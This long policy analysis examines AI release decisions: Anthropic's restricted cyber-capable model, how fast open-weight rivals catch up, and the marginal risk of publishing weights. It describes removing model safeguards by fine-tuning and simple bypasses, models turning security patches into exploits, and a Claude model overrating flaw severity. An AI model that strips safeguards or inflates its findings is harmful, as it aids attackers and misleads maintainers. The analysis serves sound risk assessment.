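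By Anthropic's count, maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, whether or not they replied to the report, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better estimate of how many patches exist, but neither number measures how many users have installed them.

The choice of count also affects how fast progress seems. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticised Anthropic for adding nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Over about the same period, the broader count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity reported in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). More than half of the reports in the ledger appeared after September, so many maintainers had probably had them for less than 90 days.

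Even so, repair is far behind discovery, mainly because people have to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated in October that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had been able to review only about 6,000. Maintainers are also short of time, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they could design patches. At least 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

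Inaccurate reports add to the burden on maintainers. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had analysed 34 of 45 new reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 described no security flaw and confirmed six as minor.

Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the findings that outside firms checked were real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without such a check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Its new scanning service also lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets findings to them sooner but leaves them with more of the work.

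A longer restriction would have helped open-source projects only if they had also gained more people to check and repair code. Anthropic originally committed up to 25 times as much to use of the model as to donations to open-source groups. Partners can use the model to find flaws and write patches, but volunteers still have to decide which patches are safe to include. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

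### Attacks and the missing comparison

If the head start worked, fewer attacks should have succeeded than would have without it. The number of known flaws has certainly grown. By mid-November 2026, cataloguing bodies had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) also attributes part of the surge to structural changes in reporting.

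Attackers have so far used few of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4 per cent of those newly recorded. The ratio had been 1.9 per cent a year earlier and 2.7 per cent at its peak in late 2023. A steady ratio would not be reassuring by itself, because the number of exploited flaws would still rise as more flaws were recorded. However, the number exploited within a month of publication held at around 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. But the total number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, and the median time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

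By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026, and attackers had exploited two of them. Attackers might have exploited so few because defenders repaired the flaws in time, or because the flaws never interested them.

None of these figures shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or had quietly kept it internal. They are also early, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, and the figures for the first half of 2026 cover less than three months after the announcement. The release of GPT-5.5, which some sceptics offer as a comparison, is weak evidence about what a public Mythos Preview would have done. It did not lead to a catastrophe, but by Epoch AI's measure GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

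The gradual expansion of Project Glasswing might provide a better comparison. About 50 organisations had access by early April, another 150 or so could join from June, and most organisations had no access. If organisations in all three groups shared their records, researchers could compare how quickly each group repaired its software and how often attackers broke in. The comparison would still be imperfect because Anthropic selected partners whose software was especially important, and attackers may target such software more often.

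### Objections to the restriction

Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it, so defenders may not have been the only ones with the model. As with any hosted model, Anthropic can cut off an intruder, but the intruder will still know about any flaws they have found. The restriction could still have been worthwhile, since a few intruders can do less damage than everyone who would have used an unprotected public version. This argument is weaker for state-backed hackers, who are more likely than ordinary criminals to get into a restricted system and may need only brief access. Anthropic required the second group of partners to meet its security requirements before using the model. Since June, it has also stored records of all use of Mythos-class models and kept them for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests.

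Another objection is that a private company decided who could defend themselves. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and other banks had no right to the same protection. Anthropic responded in part by choosing organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people, so a repair by one partner can protect many outsiders. But many organisations also run their own software, which no partner will check. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. Some critics conclude that Anthropic should have released the model sooner.

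Anthropic could have selected participants more fairly without releasing the model publicly. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would separate decisions about access from the company's commercial interests. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from security teams. This is more open than private invitations, but Anthropic still sets the criteria.

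Others suspected that the restriction was marketing. Garrity wondered whether Project Glasswing was an overhyped campaign, because Anthropic had offered so little evidence for its claims at first. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, and OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2. The programme gave Anthropic a way to earn revenue too, since partners who used up their credits could keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest. Cornelißen notes that it sells data on software flaws and ended its critical review by promoting its own products.

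*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentioned the suspicion that the danger was only a sales pitch, but considered it reasonable to release one version with safeguards and another to selected users. Epoch AI's results also count against that suspicion. They support Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit development more strongly than its claim about finding flaws. The maintainers' ratings suggest that Anthropic overstated how serious many of those flaws were.

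## How long does withholding a model keep its capabilities scarce?

Withholding a frontier model usually keeps its capabilities scarce for several months. By then other developers have built models that can do much the same, and some publish the weights. In 2026, the best open-weight models were behind the best closed models (those whose weights stay private) by about four months on one broad index and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A developer that withholds a model controls only part of this delay, because capabilities spread by several routes.

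### How capabilities spread

Withholding a model does not stop other companies from developing the same capability independently. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company can do that without using Claude Mythos Preview. Announcing a withheld model may even encourage such work, since rivals learn that the capability is within reach.

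Training also gets cheaper as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods, so groups that could not afford a capability at first can afford it later. Jack Clark, for example, estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $100,000 to perhaps $500 in five years. Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Release decisions barely affect these costs unless the developer also publishes its methods.

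A developer can keep a model entirely internal and still lose its lead as knowledge of its methods spreads. Researchers who change employers take with them what they know about which methods worked and which failed, and others pick up ideas from papers and conversations.

Stealing the weights is the fastest way to acquire a model's capabilities, because the thief gets the complete model at once. Internal models can also be stolen, so the risk depends more on the developer's security than on whether the public has access. But a limited release increases the risk if partners receive their own copies.

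Distillation depends most directly on the release decision, because a rival needs large numbers of the model's answers to train on. Outsiders can collect these through an API, perhaps using many accounts, but not from a model that stays internal. People disagree about how much rivals gain from distillation. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. His counterexample was the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

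Claude Fable 5 redirects suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model, so a rival who triggers this guard can copy only the weaker model. Honest customers may trigger it too, because someone who collects thousands of answers to study the model can look much like a rival. The guard also protects Anthropic's sales, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced its strictness. Even if the guard works perfectly, rivals can still gain the capabilities by other routes.

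In practice, competitors combine several ways of catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and deploys it widely, and others then work out what it did and reproduce it. They expect distillation to speed this up. Withholding a model delays the steps that require access to it, but it may not delay rivals who are already working on the same idea.

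### Followers catch up while leaders move on

The same few companies stay in front even though capabilities spread quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this by separating two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more actors can reach a given capability. The "performance effect" is that every actor gets a better model for the same money, which lets the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

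Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and training then becomes twice as efficient. A company with $50 million can now build the same model, but a company with $100 million can stay ahead by building one that would previously have cost $200 million.

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", with closed models repeatedly becoming able to do more valuable tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also widen the gap by training their models directly on user feedback.

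The access effect often matters more for safety than the performance effect. An attacker who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and a better model at a company elsewhere does not by itself protect the hospital. The performance effect helps defenders if the leading developer keeps giving them its newest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers have a particular duty to test and release their models responsibly, because they tend to encounter new capabilities first. They also advise governments to prepare for when dangerous capabilities are widely available.

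### Measuring the open-closed lag

The open-closed lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on a given measure. It is a useful estimate of how long a capability stays scarce, because once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it, no developer can limit who uses that model.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model by an average of four months. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

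The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. An open-weight model can pass this test while probably still being somewhat worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag grew to six months.

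Another analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score on the Progress Index, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

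The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

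### Why the figures differ

The private benchmarks probably give higher figures because developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the models' scores more than their general ability. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its own four-month figure may be too low. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily tasks even though the open-weight Kimi K3 beat it in their own combined score.

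The private figures may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. A few of the private benchmarks have also been partly exposed to closed developers, which could have helped closed models reach the thresholds early. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a difference of about four months, but nobody has measured their combined effect.

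The estimated lag can double depending on when a model is judged to have caught up, as with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, a little over four months, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks gives the same interval. Cloutier and colleagues put the lag at eight and a half months because they consider the gap closed only in May 2025, when an updated R1 matched o1-preview on their combined score.

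The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a better one comes out every three months and each is two months behind at launch, the lag rises from two months to five between launches and averages three and a half. Raschka's launch-day figures are therefore lower than a daily average like Epoch AI's would be for the same models.

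A single model can also lag by different amounts on different tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model's general capabilities similar to those of a closed model from the previous December, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but in the long simulated attacks it only got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November. AISI considers the evidence from the long attacks weaker because it had fewer of them, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

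Researchers also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI, open-weight models have caught up in about half the time they took in the previous one, most recently 4.8 months. AISI also found that the lag in hacking has shrunk. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly lower in October 2025, at three months, than in 2026, and the 17 benchmarks suggest that the lag has been growing since early 2025. A developer deciding how long to withhold a model should therefore consider a range of perhaps four to nine months, and look first at measurements of the capability it is worried about.

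### How long Mythos-level hacking stayed scarce

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, allows a rough check of these averages. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Less than four months later, Anthropic reported that similarly capable models had "now arrived". Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's model too was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During that time, how scarce the capability was depended on Z.ai's release decision as well as Anthropic's.

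Barry's measurement of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, because Mythos Preview was not yet available outside Anthropic that long before GLM-5.3's release, in January or February. The two assessments can both be right, since GLM-5.3 may be able to build the same kinds of exploits but succeed less often. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to give more weight to the independent estimate.

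The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners in June, and about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. At least one rival had therefore matched this class of model slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic had forecast in June. The lag behind Mythos 5 was within the range that AISI had measured for earlier models.

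### How much time defenders gain

Suppose a developer gives a model to defenders and withholds it from everyone else for *D* months. Rivals publish an equally capable model after a lag of *L* months, and defenders need *T* months to find and patch the flaws the model can exploit. Attackers get the capability when the developer releases its model or a rival releases an equally capable one, whichever happens first. Defenders therefore have a margin of the smaller of *D* and *L*, minus *T*.

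| Months withheld (*D*) | Months until rivals match it (*L*) | Months needed to patch (*T*) | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

If a developer withholds a model for 12 months and defenders need three months to patch, the margin is one month when rivals lag by four months, as in Epoch AI's average, and six months when they lag by nine, as on the private benchmarks. Compared with withholding the model for four months, withholding it for a year gains defenders nothing with the four-month lag and five months with the nine-month lag. A negative margin means that attackers have the capability before defenders have finished patching.

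The calculation treats *L* as fixed, but withholding a model may itself slow rivals down. Published lags also start at a closed model's public release, which may come long after the developer finished it. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If a model is ready in January and released in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the published lag is four months, but the capability was scarce for eight. If the rivals were working independently, they would have finished in September anyway, and an earlier release would only have lengthened the published lag. If they began by studying or distilling the public model, each month of delay also held them back by up to a month. The published lags don't show which of these happened.

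*D* also needs care, because strong safeguards can extend the defenders' head start beyond a public release. Planning around an average lag is risky because attackers need only one sufficiently capable model, which may arrive sooner than average.

Patching time varies even more than the lag. A large software company may realistically patch within three months, but that is optimistic for many of the volunteer projects that have struggled to keep up with Anthropic's reports. The same restriction can therefore leave one organisation with plenty of spare time after patching and another with none.

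Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who can use it to find the flaw before users receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested whether an open-weight model could do this by itself. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

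The preparation cost much more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its work against Firefox, including experiments and a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success, so the result does not apply equally to all software. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview, a restricted model, could turn security patches for Firefox and Windows into exploits. Ament and colleagues show that this ability is no longer confined to restricted models, but they make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

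For defenders, *T* must therefore include the time needed to deliver an update. If a company uses a restricted model to find more flaws but is slow to distribute the repairs, its published fixes reveal more flaws that attackers can exploit before users are protected. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built an exploit in less than two days.

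## What changes when a model's weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up control of the model. Researchers, smaller companies and governments get a model that no firm can take away from them. The danger depends largely on how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is hard to measure and changes as other developers publish their own models.

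### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model closed for too long can still publish its weights, but one that publishes too early cannot take them back, even if someone later connects the model to better tools and it proves far more dangerous than the tests suggested. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. They work at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, and at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

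Licences do little to limit use. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A developer can also ask websites to stop offering the files, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who already have copies can keep sharing them directly.

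Safeguards built into the weights are fragile too. Users can weaken them by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and attackers can remove them. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

Most attackers would not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because once one capable team has done so and published the altered copy, anyone can download it. Hardware is a better barrier than skill, because the largest models are expensive to run and modify. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But this barrier is temporary if models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards continue to match frontier models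 within a year.

People who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. Companies that host open-weight models for customers know which models they run, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers work with them. Developers can also add hidden marks that help trace a model or its outputs, but others can remove these with some effort. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for one whose developer can check its records.

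### Marginal risk in six steps

The loss of control matters most if the model lets people do harm that they could not have done otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing this added danger, or marginal risk. The group of 25 included people from Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. One of their examples was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

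1. Identify the threat. Attackers could use a model to search programs for flaws. They might be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Assess the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them.
3. Assess the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything.
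4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that developers of closed models could reliably catch such users, because searching for flaws is often legitimate.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Language models were already improving the tools that test open-source software, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
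6. State the assumptions. Defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and improved models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had already demonstrably caused harm, some could run on a phone, and no good defence was in sight.

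The conclusion about software flaws no longer holds up well, mainly because of steps four and six. In 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a government test that simulated a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The security firm Irregular found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long sessions than the earlier GLM-5.2. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's research into new flaws did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

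These tests measure ability and do not show that criminals have used it, but they make it harder to assume that the balance between attack and defence will hold. Large companies with restricted models may still have better tools than their attackers, but many volunteer projects probably do not.

The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. The same model may add a lot to a web search, a little to a closed model with imperfect filters, and nothing to the best open-weight model. Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had not completed all the steps, but noted that this did not make those studies wrong. Their framework is also not a complete method for deciding on a release. It does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen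 threats, and they chose not to consider AI takeover.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled team of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing, enough to train the model further but not to build a similar one from scratch.

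OpenAI researchers first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it remained as capable as before. They then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model, o3, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the worst-case version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

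In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3, and the extra training made little difference. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

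This test is strong because it examined what an attacker could turn the model into, while earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused. The comparison may have exaggerated the marginal risk, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training. But they used little training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Attackers can also keep trying for years with tools that did not exist in 2025.

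Test questions only partly measure whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. It also does not show whether the models would have helped people with more training, or how much later models would help. Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. Open-weight models follow closed ones by several months, so the trial is most reassuring about open-weight models published up to about early 2026.

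### Small additions to a rising baseline

A developer that compares its model only with the best existing ones may find that releasing it adds little risk. The next developer then uses that model as its own baseline. After several releases, open-weight models may have become much more dangerous, even though each release looked acceptable.

Test results from NIST, the US standards agency, show how this can happen. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of hacking puzzles. The table gives the percentage scores of four open-weight models from 2025, in order of release.

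| Model | CVE-Bench | Gain over previous model | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | – | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 9.3 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 6.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 8.3 | 40.0 |

Suppose developers had agreed to publish a model only if it scored less than ten points above the best open-weight model on CVE-Bench. The rule would have allowed all three later releases, even though the best score nearly doubled within a year. The pattern is less consistent on Cybench, where the same rule would have blocked R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than gpt-oss.

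One argument for publishing weights is that a developer controls only its own releases, so if an equally capable model is already available, withholding another sacrifices its benefits and prevents little harm. This argument is good when the two models are exact substitutes, but weaker when the new one is slightly better. If every developer relies on it, the total risk can keep growing without any one of them being clearly responsible.

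Another reply is that defences also improve, so a higher score need not lead to more harm. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change with both model capabilities and society's defences, which is a reason to repeat the assessment for each release. But someone has to check that the defences have improved. Even in software, where known flaws can be fixed, repairs have often lagged behind discovery.

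Developers could also set a fixed limit that does not move with the baseline. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level. A fixed limit would solve the problem if every leading developer respected it, but once one of them publishes a model above the limit, the others gain much less safety by staying below it.

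### Removing dangerous abilities before publication

Since others can remove a published model's safeguards, a developer may prefer to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company did not want the model to extend what freely available models could do.

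Moonshot used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to measure the effect of filtering the training data. A version trained with the removed material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

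The choice of baseline matters here too. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored almost 48 points above its predecessor, but DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Moonshot could argue that its model added nothing to the hacking ability already available, but a single test run by the developer is weak evidence for that.

Filtering may have had a limited effect partly because it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering probably affected only that additional training. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. A model that gets better at long programming tasks may overcome those weaknesses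 even if its training data contains no examples of attacks.

Filtering data looks more promising when it starts at the beginning of training. Tse and colleagues cite several 2025 studies, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than models corrected afterwards. Filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. But partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources when training gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

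Even a model trained on well-filtered data can use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Developers also cannot yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability.

Researchers working on tamper resistance are trying to make safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker would almost have to retrain the model. The results have been disappointing so far. Tse and colleagues report that methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have often only hidden it, and that researchers have recovered it with little additional training. Some tests have also overstated how durable these defences were.

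A newer idea is to confine selected abilities to separate parts of the model, so the developer can publish the rest without them. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. The American developer Thinking Machines writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that it is also studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

### The benefits of openness

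Open weights let outsiders do some safety research that they could not do otherwise. Researchers who study how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour need access to its parameters. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas closed developers often retire old versions. Some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

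A closed developer can give outsiders it trusts similar access, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors, but it then chooses who may examine its model. Critics can examine published weights without the developer's permission.

Publishing a model's weights also helps new competitors. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices, which companies building on the published weights could avoid spending. Competitors can also use open models to train new ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final training phase of its first model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Publishing weights does much less to reduce concentration among suppliers of chips and computing.

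A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and people can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Users can also keep running the model if its developer closes or a government intervenes. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such protection when a US export directive interrupted their access. Users of open-weight models still depend on someone to publish the next one.

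The largest claim for openness is that it prevents a few firms or states from controlling AI. In the 2024 Princeton Engineering essay *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called concentrated corporate power perhaps the biggest danger of AI and described open models as an antidote. They had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did. That finding concerned much weaker models, but the argument about power does not depend on that evidence.

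How well open weights counter a company's power depends on where that power comes from. If the company gains power by deciding who may use AI at all, a good open-weight alternative weakens that power considerably. If the power comes from having the very best model, for instance to speed up the company's own research, an open-weight model that is several months behind may not be enough.

Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Nvidia sells chips to people who run both open and closed models, while open-weight models compete directly with Anthropic's products. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders.

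### Proposals for tiered release

Several groups have proposed rules that would keep most models open and restrict only the most dangerous ones. Tse and colleagues published theirs in November 2026. Özcan and colleagues' 2025 proposal relies more on outside standards.

| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | The model's worst-case abilities, who might use it and where, and how well society could cope | Evidence of safety, judged by shared standards |
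| Lower-risk models | Publish the weights | Publish the weights |
| Riskier models | Staged or restricted access, or hosting while the developer evaluates publication | Downloads for verified researchers, or use in a controlled environment without the weights |
| Most dangerous models | Suspend the release | Possibly no form of open release |

Thinking Machines puts more emphasis on preparation. It wants to test models thoroughly, then release them in stages and support defenders so that the people affected are ready when the weights are published.

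Tse and colleagues would set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That saves effort on harmless models, but it brings back the rising-baseline problem, since a model well below the frontier in 2027 may be more capable than any that existed in 2025. To prevent this, they propose fixed "red lines" for unacceptable risks and periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

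The intermediate options differ in how much control the developer keeps. Meta tried to restrict who could have its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the weights soon became available to almost anyone. Letting researchers study a model in a controlled environment is safer because they never receive a copy, but it takes away some of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

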